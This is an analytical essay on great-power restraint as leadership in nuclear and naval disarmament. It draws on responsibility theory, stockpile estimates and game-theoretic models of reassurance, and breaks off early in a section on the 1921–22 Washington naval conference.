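# Great-power restraint as leadership in disarmament: what one or two major states can achieve

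## What it means for a great power to lead by restraint

A great power leads by restraint when it limits or gives up a weapon before its rivals agree to do the same, hoping they will follow. The United States tried this with battleships in 1921 and biological weapons in 1969. Mikhail Gorbachev tried it with Soviet nuclear tests in 1985. Diplomats and researchers now discuss similar steps for artificial intelligence. The usual alternatives are to build up first and bargain from strength, or to wait for a treaty that binds everyone at once.

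In his introduction to *Disarmament and Limitation of Armaments* (1992), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the French lawyer Serge Sur wrote that most experts and officials had long viewed unilateral measures with "disdain and distrust". Treaties had the prestige, while a state acting alone looked as if it had either been misled by its own pacifists or was making propaganda. Sur thought this view went too far. He argued that every decision about arms is ultimately a state's own decision about its security, so states limited their weapons on their own long before they negotiated treaties, and they still do so in the gaps between treaties.

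### The basic terms

Arms control is any limit on weapons that states agree on or impose on themselves, whether or not it reduces them. Disarmament is narrower and means reducing or eliminating weapons. A state can practise arms control without disarming. In 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its nuclear stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the actual stockpile at about 225 in *World nuclear forces*, the yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Britain's self-imposed limit, which is arms control of a sort, therefore leaves it room to add about 35 warheads.

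A unilateral initiative is a limit or cut that a state makes without first securing the same from others. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) defines such initiatives as steps taken "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". The word "necessarily" matters because most leaders who take these steps hope for something in return. If a rival then announces a matching cut without a treaty, the two cuts are called reciprocal unilateral measures. A moratorium is a declared pause in an activity, such as nuclear testing, which the state can end at will.

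Treaties often provide for inspections and data exchanges to verify that states are keeping to a limit. Unilateral initiatives usually provide for neither, so other governments rely on their own satellites and intelligence. The state that has acted can help by showing its compliance openly, which Bidgood and Revill call "demonstrative verification".

### Where the duty is supposed to come from

Great-power responsibility is the claim that the strongest states have special duties to the rest of the world, including restraint in arms. It is one argument for why these states should go first in disarmament.

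The United Nations Charter of 1945 links great-power privilege to arms limits. The UN's founders had watched the League of Nations fail and concluded that an organisation of formally equal states would be helpless unless the powerful had a reason to take part. They gave five states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. In return, the five took on special responsibilities for keeping the peace. The Charter also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments.

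The idea slightly predates the Charter. Loke's *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* traces it to Alfred Zimmern, who hoped in 1939 that moral responsibility would one day turn the Great Powers into "Great Responsibles". Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, gave the idea its standard form. Arms Control Wonk's *Hedley Bull* (2012) also ranks him among the founders of modern arms control theory. In Bull's account, a great power needs both strength and recognition, by other states and by its own leaders and people, that it has special rights and duties. Those duties are to manage relations among the great powers and to steer relations between them and everyone else.

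Bull never claimed that great powers reliably do this. His 1980 essay on the United States and the Soviet Union was titled "The Great Irresponsibles?". In *State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics*, Considine and Souter (2021) summarise his view that great powers should take other states' interests into account and treat the preservation of international order as an interest of their own. If they fail, others may challenge their standing as "responsible managers", which is conditional and can be lost.

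Bull's argument that great powers have a duty to maintain order does not by itself support disarmament, because a government that believes nuclear deterrence keeps the peace can fulfil that duty by keeping its arsenal in good repair. The case for restraint needs a further premise, either that the arsenals themselves endanger order or that other states will not accept limits while the strongest refuse them.

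The fullest modern treatment is the 2012 book *Special Responsibilities*. Its central claim is that special responsibilities reconcile the legal equality of states with their very unequal power, and that a strong state gains real influence when others accept its role as legitimate. In the chapter *Special responsibilities in world politics* (2012), Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues criticize earlier writers for reserving such duties for great powers as a group, denying that a lone superpower could hold them, and assuming one fixed distribution across every field. They argue that the distribution varies by field, so a state might carry a heavy duty on nuclear weapons and a light one on finance.

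Which states have a duty to lead by restraint depends on the grounds for that duty, as two speeches by Barack Obama show. In Prague in 2009, Obama said that the United States had a moral responsibility to act on disarmament because it was the only nuclear power to have used a nuclear weapon. In China that November, in remarks that open Bukovansky and colleagues' *Introduction* (2012), he welcomed a larger Chinese role in which "a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". The Prague argument rests on history, so it applies permanently to one country. If the duty instead grows with a state's capacity, as Obama argued in China, a rising power cannot leave restraint to the old ones.

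Many governments accept some form of the claim. *Nuclear Responsibilities and the NPT* (2025), from the British research group BASIC, analysed what states said at that year's preparatory meeting for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that commits its members to pursue disarmament. These states assigned common responsibilities to all countries and special ones to the nuclear-weapon states, above all the five permanent members of the Security Council.

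### Two replies

Realists explain world politics by power and self-interest. In their view, as Considine and Souter report it, a state's main responsibility is to use nuclear deterrence to protect itself and its own citizens, and it owes restraint to nobody else. Not every realist rejects the word "responsibility". Kenneth Waltz accepted that the most capable states take on special tasks, but thought they did so because they had the largest stake in the system. The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Loke quotes, observed that realists treat responsibility as "a kind of intellectual loose end".

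The United States and Russia made large nuclear cuts. In his review of *Special Responsibilities* (2013), Stephen Walt thinks one cannot tell from the record whether they did so because they had accepted a special responsibility or because cuts saved money and steadied relations. He points out that both countries kept paying to modernise the weapons they retained.

This seems right about motives, but it weakens the case for restraint less than it might appear to. Scrapping weapons to save money still reduces arsenals, and Bidgood and Revill note that steps taken purely out of self-interest can still improve relations between states. The objection has more force on how far restraint will go. If Walt is right, great powers will mostly give up weapons they no longer want, so when a state renounces a weapon, it is worth asking how much the state valued it at the time.

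The second reply comes from critics who think talk of responsibility protects privilege. In 2022 British diplomats assured Non-Proliferation Treaty members that their country took its responsibilities as a nuclear-weapon state seriously and would champion transparency. The University of Auckland's *No such thing as 'nuclear responsible'* (2022) warns that repeating such language entrenches the existing idea of what is acceptable in nuclear politics. Britain is an awkward example for those who defend such language, because in 2021 its government raised the warhead ceiling and stopped publishing the size of its stockpile.

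Some defenders of the concept share the worry. William Walker, who coined the phrase "responsible nuclear sovereignty", compared a state that hides behind it to an alcoholic who resists giving up drink by pointing to good manners and self-control. The word "responsible" can also help a state gain acceptance as a nuclear power. In 2005 George W. Bush declared India a responsible nuclear state, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both supporters and opponents of a ban on nuclear weapons have appealed to responsibility. When 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty banning the weapons, its supporters called possession irresponsible, while the United States, Britain and France invoked a "common responsibility" to protect the security system they thought the ban would undermine.

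What happens to the weapons is better evidence of who is leading than a word that Britain, India and the ban's supporters can all claim.

### Kinds of restraint

Restraint can be declared or physical, and China has practiced both. Its government has long pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, a policy known as no first use, and it repeated the pledge in November 2025. For decades it also stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a sudden first strike harder regardless of the pledge. Kristensen and Korda now think that China may have placed a small number of warheads, perhaps 34, with operational forces, though they stress the uncertainty. If so, China has loosened its physical restraint without changing its declared policy.

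Restraint can also be temporary or permanent, and physical measures are less final than they look. The United States deploys 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, one per missile, and keeps another 400 in storage, so it could put many of them back. Retiring a warhead is harder to reverse, and dismantling it is harder still. A moratorium with an end date is weaker on paper than a renunciation, but Jayantha Dhanapala, then UNIDIR's director, pointed out in 1992 that no unilateral measure legally binds a state unless the state writes it into domestic law, and that all such measures are easier to withdraw than a negotiated agreement.

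A great power can make its restraint conditional on its rival's response. Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing was to run from 6 August 1985 to 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped testing. Such a condition gives the rival a reason to respond, but it also lets the rival end the restraint by doing nothing. An unconditional cut doesn't depend on a response, but it gives the rival a benefit without requiring anything in return.

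Finally, restraint can come from one state or from two acting in parallel. A state acting alone can move quickly and doesn't have to agree on definitions with anyone. Two states acting in parallel keep much of that freedom, because each can make the cuts that suit its own forces. This helps when their forces differ, which is a common reason treaty talks take years.

### What two states could remove by themselves

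In nuclear weapons the case for looking at one or two powers is largely arithmetic. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the world had 9,745 usable warheads, meaning those in military stockpiles, whether deployed or in storage. Russia and the United States held 83 per cent of them. Suppose both halved their stockpiles and nobody else moved:

| Holder | Usable warheads, January 2026 | After the two halve |
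|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,850 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| Other six nuclear-armed states | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| World | 9,745 | 5,695 |

That removes 4,050 warheads, about 42 per cent of the total. Even if Russia did not reciprocate, the American cut would remove 1,850, more than the other seven nuclear-armed states have combined (1,645).

If the United States and Russia halved their nuclear stockpiles, both would still have far more warheads than any other country. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country has now. After the cut, 1,000 Chinese warheads would equal a little over half of the American stockpile, and American planners would be less comfortable with that smaller lead.

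The halving would also be less drastic than it sounds, because each country could reach the target without giving up any deployed weapons. The United States keeps about 1,930 warheads in storage and Russia about 2,604. Russia does not have enough long-range warheads in storage, so at least 1,390 of those it gave up would have to be tactical warheads, which have shorter ranges and are meant for battlefield or regional use.

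All these figures are estimates. The head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026. Russia and the United States stopped regularly exchanging official data in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals. The treaty expired in February 2026. Warheads removed from the usable stockpile are not necessarily destroyed. The two countries have some 2,360 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, and dismantlement appears to be slowing.

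### Four yardsticks

Scrapping a battleship and pausing a nuclear test are very different acts. It helps to compare them on four separate results, since a measure can do well on one and fail on the rest.

Direct reduction is the number of weapons a state eliminates even if no other state follows, as in the table above. An accurate count excludes weapons that were already due to be scrapped. A moratorium may produce no direct reduction and still be worth having.

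The rival's response is harder to judge. A rival may match the step fully or in part, ignore it, or take advantage of it. A response within weeks is easier to attribute to the first move than one that comes years later under a new leader, but even a quick response may have had other causes, such as a budget crisis at home.

Spread to third states means that countries outside the original rivalry also adopt the limit. Counting signatures overstates a measure's spread, because a state that could never have built the weapon gives up nothing by signing. Adoption matters more among states that could build the weapon and have some reason to refuse the limit.

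Durability is how long the restraint lasts, and whether it outlives the leader who announced it and the good relations that made it possible. Restraint that ends has not always failed. In 2019 Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which had ended by March 2026. Dmitry Stefanovich, in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe while it lasted.

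## How one state's restraint can change what others do

A government that gives up a weapon first is betting that its rival will do the same. The rival may refuse because it wants an advantage or because it is afraid, and restraint is much better at easing fear than at curbing ambition. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate the two motives.

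### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two states must each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both arm, each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival arms gets 0. The payoff from arming alone determines whether a state does better to match its rival's restraint or to exploit it.

| A state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival arms |
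|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Arm, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two states, a state that arms alone gets a payoff of 5 and its restrained rival gets 0. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both arm. Arming is therefore the better choice whatever the other state does, so in a single round two rational states both arm and get 2, although both could have had 4. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues described cooperation in this game as showing trust and defection as showing suspicion. But defection need not show suspicion, because a player would gain more by defecting even if certain that the other would cooperate.

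In an assurance game, both states like mutual restraint best, and each arms only if it doubts the other. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2, and restraint alone 0. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above two thirds. A state that puts the chance at one half expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from arming, so it arms even though it would much prefer that neither side did.

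*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024) shows that trust must also be mutual. If everyone knows that state A is peaceful, but A has serious doubts about state B, A will arm as a precaution. B knows about these doubts, expects A to arm, and arms as well. So to start mutual restraint, a great power needs its rival to believe both that it is peaceful and that it trusts the rival.

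### Gestures that a hostile state would not copy

Real governments do not know which of these games they are in, because each knows only its own payoffs. A hostile state has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and a trustworthy one has those of the assurance game. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this uncertainty. He defines trust as one state's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

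Suppose a state thinks there is a one-half chance that its rival is trustworthy. Trustworthy rivals will hold back and hostile ones will arm. The rival now makes a gesture, such as scrapping some missiles, which trustworthy states make 90 per cent of the time and hostile ones 30 per cent. Out of 100 possible rivals, 50 are trustworthy, and 45 of those make the gesture. The other 50 are hostile, and 15 of those make it. The state should therefore raise the chance that its rival is trustworthy to 45 in 60, or 75 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold. Restraint is now worth 3 on average and arming 2.75, so the state holds back.

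If hostile states make the same gesture 60 per cent of the time, 30 of them make it, and the chance that a state making it is trustworthy is only 45 in 75, or 60 per cent. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so the state arms. Its decision differs from the first case only because more hostile states make the gesture, since trustworthy states behave the same way in both. If a state initially puts the chance that its rival is trustworthy at one half, a gesture will persuade it to choose restraint only if trustworthy states are more than twice as likely as hostile ones to make that gesture.

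Deeper suspicion is harder to shift. A state that sees a 25 per cent chance that its rival is not hostile would raise that only to 50 per cent after the more convincing gesture. A second gesture of the same quality would raise it to 75 per cent, but only on the generous assumption that a hostile state that has bluffed once is no more likely to bluff the second time than it was the first. If the rival could make the more convincing gesture but does not, a state that started at 50 per cent should drop to about 13 per cent.

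A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with hostile plans would lose too much by copying it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains Kydd's account of why a hostile state loses more from the same act. Peaceful and hostile states suffer equally if someone exploits their restraint, but only the hostile state also gives up a chance to exploit others. A peaceful state is therefore always slightly more willing to take the risk.

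Kydd's model has two rounds, and the stakes are usually higher in the second. If the first-round stakes are too low, a hostile state will cooperate to lull its rival. If they are too high, even a peaceful state will not risk cooperating. Between these extremes is a range of stakes at which peaceful states cooperate and hostile ones do not. Kydd proves that such a range exists however low trust is at the start, and that deeper mistrust requires a smaller first step. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, reply that real conditions are almost never right for this to work.

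Other states do not always respond to restraint. Between 1953 and 1961, in the first big Soviet cuts of the Cold War, Nikita Khrushchev reduced the armed forces by more than two million men. According to *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway 1998), the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic trouble had forced on Moscow, and made no cooperative response. In Kydd's terms, American officials thought a hostile Soviet Union would have made the same cuts. They had some reason to think so, because the Soviet economy needed the manpower and Khrushchev was boasting about his missiles. Cuts that save money are weaker evidence of a state's intentions than cuts that require a sacrifice.

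Yoder and Haynes tested the theory in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each game, the experimenters paired two players at random and privately told each one their own type, benign or hostile. In the second of two rounds, benign players could earn the most ($1) if both players cooperated, and hostile players if they exploited a partner who cooperated. Everyone knew the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. After seeing their partner's first move, each player guessed the partner's type and then chose again.

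Cooperative signals carried more information when first-round stakes were higher. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of them at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players noticed the difference and adjusted their trust. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted.

Kydd's model implied that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, but the students cooperated much less often. When the chance of a benign partner was one third, benign pairs fell into conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for a defence ministry, but cooperation was easier for them than it is for governments. They knew the exact odds and could not misread a move, and Yoder and Haynes had deliberately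 chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. Kydd seems right about which gestures work but too hopeful about how well they work on a very suspicious rival.

### Moving first and being seen

So far, both states have made the final choice to arm or hold back at the same time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a version in which one state commits first and the other sees the move before choosing. With the assurance payoffs above, a state that arms first can expect its rival to arm too, for a payoff of 2. A state that holds back first gets 4 if the rival is trustworthy and 0 if it is hostile. It should hold back if 4p is greater than 2, which means it believes the chance of a trustworthy rival is above one half. The threshold was two thirds in the simultaneous game, and it is lower here because the leader can no longer hope to arm while its rival holds back.

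The advantage of going first depends on the rival seeing the move correctly. If a trustworthy rival mistakes restraint for arming one time in ten, and arms in response, the leader must be about 56 per cent confident that the rival is trustworthy. If the rival makes that mistake one time in four, the required confidence returns to two thirds and the leader gains nothing by going first. The model also assumes that the first move is final. A government that can quietly re-arm while its rival is still deciding has not met that condition, so a moratorium is less persuasive than scrapping missiles.

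A misreading does more damage when the state that was misread doesn't know about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if two peaceful states play repeatedly and both know how each move looked to the other side, they eventually settle into peace, because a state whose move was misread can try again. If each keeps its impressions to itself, one mistake can set off retaliation that looks unprovoked, and the two can end up in a permanent conflict that neither wanted. It is therefore useful for a state to tell its rival what it thinks the rival has done, even when the message is an accusation.

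Demonstrative verification can reduce such mistakes. The state that moves first might invite foreign officials into a converted plant, publish records, or leave equipment where satellites can photograph it. The rival doesn't have to agree to anything or open its own sites in return. But the state that moves first decides what to show, and may leave out what its rival most wants to see.

In January 2019, the Russian government displayed its 9M729 missile to foreign representatives. The United States had accused Russia of building the missile in violation of the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The display could not settle the argument, which was about how far the missile could fly, because nobody can tell that by looking at one on the ground. In Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich writes that Washington and most NATO capitals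 seemingly ignored the event.

### Osgood's plan for reducing tension

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction) around 1960. He thought that each superpower saw the other as an implacable enemy and explained away any single friendly act, so he wanted one side to make a whole series of them. His rules come to roughly this:

1. Announce a general policy of reducing tension before making any concession.
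2. Announce each step in advance and say that it belongs to that policy.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Carry out every step on schedule, even without a promise in return.
5. Choose steps that the rival can check.
6. Keep going for some time if it does not respond.
7. Spread the steps over different weapons and regions, so that no single defence becomes dangerously weak.
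8. Keep enough nuclear and conventional force to deter an attack. If the rival exploits a step, resist in proportion and then return to the plan.
9. If it reciprocates, make the next step somewhat bolder.

The first step in Osgood's GRIT plan is small by design, so a hostile state could easily fake it. Persistence is harder to fake, because a state that is only pretending has to keep making concessions for months, on a published schedule, with no guarantee of gaining anything. Writers most often compare the plan with John F. Kennedy's conciliatory steps of 1963.

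Some supporters went further than Osgood. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz summarised a strategy in which a step counted as genuine only if the state taking it demanded nothing in return, before or after. He wanted that state to publicise its plans inside the rival country if it could. Horowitz sympathised with the idea but doubted its psychology. He argued that its advocates expected calm reasoning from officials under stress and from arms workers whose jobs depended on the Cold War.

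The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and others tested GRIT in laboratory games during the 1970s and 1980s. In one experiment, 96 people, half of them women, faced a simulated player that cooperated half the time for the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it kept doing so with a control group, but with the GRIT group it announced a conciliatory policy and followed it, with some retaliation. In the last ten, it always cooperated with everyone. The GRIT group cooperated more than the control group, even when its members chose second and could easily have exploited the simulated player's cooperation.

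The simulated player treated both groups identically in the last ten rounds, so the experiment also tested whether GRIT had a lasting effect. It could not separate the effects of the announcements, the consistent behaviour and the retaliation, because the GRIT group got all three together. In other experiments, Lindskold found support for several parts of the plan separately. For example, announcing a cooperative intention raised cooperation, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Unlike national leaders, the players in these games did not have to persuade a parliament or a general staff.

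### Reciprocity over many rounds

Restraint can make sense even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. With the payoffs above, a state that breaks mutual restraint gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4), but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4) if its rival responds by arming for good. Restraint is then worth maintaining as long as the chance of another round is at least one third each time. Each side holds back because it expects the other to punish a breach, so neither has to trust the other's motives.

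Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, held a tournament to find which strategy does best in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists submitted 14 computer programs, and each program played every other. The winner was one of the simplest, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Anatol Rapoport, who had also worked on *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, submitted it. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

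Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent, but it won Axelrod's tournaments on total points because it got so many opponents to cooperate. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and is easy to understand. However, it handles mistakes badly. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one misreads a single move, they can go on punishing each other in turn indefinitely. GRIT handles mistakes better because the initiator keeps making conciliatory moves without waiting for a response.

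Bunn and Holloway compare both strategies with a third, conditional reciprocity, in which a state offers to act if its rival does something specific.

| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a response | Invites one | Only by implication | Demands one |
| Who chooses the response | The rival | The rival | The initiator |
| Takes further steps if the rival does nothing | Yes | No | No |

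Statistical studies of superpower behaviour cited by Bunn and Holloway found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single friendly act with no request attached was apparently not enough to overcome the other side's bureaucratic inertia. In their own history of Soviet and American measures, however, conditional offers worked most often. All but one of the measures that drew a response between 1957 and 1972 were conditional. The exception was the protection of reconnaissance satellites, which each side left alone as long as the other did.

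This record makes conditional offers look more effective than they are. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional offer in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis, so the initiating state probably had a good idea of its rival's answer before making the offer. Conditional offers are therefore a safe way to carry out a bargain, but these cases provide little evidence about whether they can change a rival's mind. Bunn and Holloway credit the most important long-term results to an unconditional measure, the Soviet troop cuts that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988.

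The discussion so far concerns two players. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) tested groups of different sizes in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, keeping the payoffs for the main outcomes the same, and found that cooperation fell as the groups grew. Restraint that holds between two nuclear powers may therefore be harder to maintain once a third joins.

### Routes that need less trust

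A rival may match a state's restraint even if its view of that state hasn't changed. Some weapons exist mainly to counter others, so one state's restraint can remove its rival's military reason to build. Missile defences are the standard example, because they give an opponent a reason to add missiles to get through them. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Soviet defences were putting him under pressure to build American ones. He proposed mutual restraint and told Congress that deployment should wait for talks. When the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate in 1968, American satellite images showed that work had stopped at one new Moscow site that was two-thirds complete.

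Bunn and Holloway treat this as partial reciprocity and think it contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. It did not end the arms race. The United States was developing multiple-warhead missiles at the same time and later deployed them.

Restraint can also strengthen the people in the rival state who want to spend less on weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes a school of thought that blames war on military and industrial interest groups and values arms agreements largely because they weaken those groups and free their money for other uses. Critics reply that political conflict creates these groups, so weakening them does not remove the conflict. Legislators can cut weapons funding without settling this argument. In 1985 the Reagan administration tested an anti-satellite weapon even though Moscow had suspended its own tests.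 Congress then cut off money for further American tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviet Union continued its suspension.

This route works best where a legislature can overrule the executive. It can also backfire on the government that goes first. Bunn and Holloway suggest that the failure of Khrushchev's troop cuts may have convinced the old guard in Moscow that unilateral measures had little value beyond propaganda. After Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, the Soviet Union increased its forces again.

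Third, a state can appeal directly to its rival's allies and voters. In September 2019 Vladimir Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen states, and to the heads of NATO and the European Union, to explain Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. According to Stefanovich, Washington showed no interest in discussing it until early 2022. Publicizing an offer this way puts pressure on the rival, but it also makes the offer look less sincere, because it can easily seem like an attempt to split an alliance. American officials had interpreted Khrushchev's cuts that way.

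Tong Zhao, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks great powers should let others take the credit. He argues that Moscow and Beijing are now more likely to oppose a sensible measure if Washington proposes it than if a third country does. He wants the United States to encourage partners, particularly in the Global South, to take the lead at the United Nations. This kind of leadership works best when it goes unnoticed. It follows the same logic as costly signals, because a state that gives up the credit is harder to accuse of acting for prestige.

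Finally, restraint can spread as a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the process in 1998. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of states accept the norm, many others follow quickly in a "cascade", partly because governments want to be respectable members of international society. Eventually officials take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink's examples include the ban on anti-personnel mines. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed a treaty by the end of that year.

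Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A great power's restraint should count most when it is one of these states. The mines treaty was a success, but the United States, Russia and China all stayed outside it, which shows that a norm can cascade through other states without reaching the strongest ones.

Norms can also start with major powers. The United States and the Soviet Union left each other's reconnaissance satellites alone for years before treaties in 1967 and 1972 gave that practice legal form. Many countries have long promoted advance notice of missile launches. China resisted a formal agreement on this with the United States but now sometimes gives such notice. Zhao takes this as evidence that long exposure to a norm can weaken a tradition of military secrecy.

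### The objection that rivals build anyway

Every route so far depends on a rival paying attention to what the other side does. In 1979 Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, told Congress that American restraint had not affected Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

Many of the former American officials interviewed for *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cited this remark. The study, written for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), reviews American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and disputes the action-reaction thesis, which holds that American weapons programmes drive other countries' programmes. Critics of the American programmes often infer that other countries would hold back if the United States did. Trachtenberg and colleagues found no evidence for this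 and argue that American inaction often prompted rivals to act. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, told them that when the United States reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, Moscow did not do the same.

They also cite evidence that Soviet weapons production had domestic causes. A 1995 study for the Pentagon concluded that the growth in weapon numbers came mainly from a vast defence industry that needed steady work. If so, American restraint could not have slowed production much, because the factories would have needed the work anyway.

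The case is weaker than Brown's line suggests, partly because it depends on what counts as restraint. From 1966 to 1979 the United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles, and some writers concluded that Moscow did not respond to restraint because the Soviet Union built up its forces in those years. Bunn and Holloway leave this period out of their history. American warheads able to hit the Soviet Union did not decline, because new missiles carried several each, so Soviet planners who counted warheads would have seen no restraint to reciprocate. As far as Bunn and Holloway know, Washington also neither invited nor wanted a Soviet response.

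Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two sides influenced each other and reject only the idea that the United States led the race. Some of their own sources are more moderate than their conclusion. The 1995 study found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology. An official Pentagon history from 1981, which they quote, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about both action-reaction cycles and inexorable Soviet designs. The events of 1991 also count against the claim that restraint never produced restraint. That year, Gorbachev answered George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons with large cuts of his own in about a week.

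The objection does hold against the common hope that a rival will follow a state that buys fewer weapons without announcing it or asking for anything in return. Domestic conditions also affect when a rival can respond. A rival whose factories are busy with a new generation of missiles will find it hard to stop, while one that is short of money may be looking for a reason to cut back.

### Conditions for success

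Bidgood and Revill recommend that a state trying to rebuild trust tell its rival privately before making a public announcement, so that the step looks less like a stunt, and pursue several ways of building confidence at once. In their view, a state that wants matching cuts should act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their forces, choose a step that requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and build on arms control that already works. A state that wants a treaty should spell out what its measure covers, show publicly that it has carried it out even if nobody responds, explain how it would fit into negotiations, and prepare for those negotiations early.

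Much of this agrees with the theory. A hostile state would avoid steps that require sacrifice and cannot be reversed, and open proof of compliance reduces misreading. The advice on privacy departs from Osgood, who wanted public announcements from the beginning, though a government can brief its rival privately first and make a public announcement soon after. More fundamentally, Osgood designed GRIT for enemies, whereas Bidgood and Revill conclude that "a fair amount of trust and mutual respect must already exist" for a rival to read the signal correctly. Yoder and Haynes's results suggest the same. If they are right, restraint is least likely to work between the most distrustful rivals, even though they need it most.

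Their advice rests on three cases: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet pause in nuclear testing in 1985 and the cuts of 1991. All three were American or Soviet initiatives, and Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that the small number of cases limits how far the findings generalise. Rabia Akhtar, writing in the same study about India and Pakistan, doubts that unilateral steps there lead to negotiated agreements. She thinks such steps are valuable because they gain time and make a crisis more predictable.

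Three cases are also too few to isolate the effect of each condition. Private warning cannot be essential, since the United States apparently gave Moscow none in 1969 and a treaty still followed. In 1991 Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him, but the two men already got on well, the cuts were large, and both countries were finishing a round of modernisation. Bidgood and Revill cannot say whether the personal approach, the relationship or the size of the cuts did most to convince Gorbachev. They think the timing played some part, and expect nuclear initiatives to have a better chance once today's modernisation programmes level off.

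## The Washington naval conference of 1921–22

In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap thirty American warships if Britain and Japan would scrap many of theirs. Three months later the three countries, with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the largest warships until the end of 1936. Hughes had told the delegates that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone, so the United States would have kept its ships if the others had refused.

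### The battleship race

The ships in question were battleships and battle cruisers, together called capital ships. Battle cruisers carried similar guns to battleships but were faster and usually less heavily armoured. In 1916 Congress had authorised 156 new warships, including 16 capital ships. Woodrow Wilson wanted a navy equal to Britain's, partly to pressure Britain into accepting the League of Nations. During the war American shipyards concentrated on destroyers, so 15 of the capital ships were still unfinished in autumn 1921.

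Japan's admirals regarded the United States as their most likely enemy and planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget, according to historian John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest, 2021).

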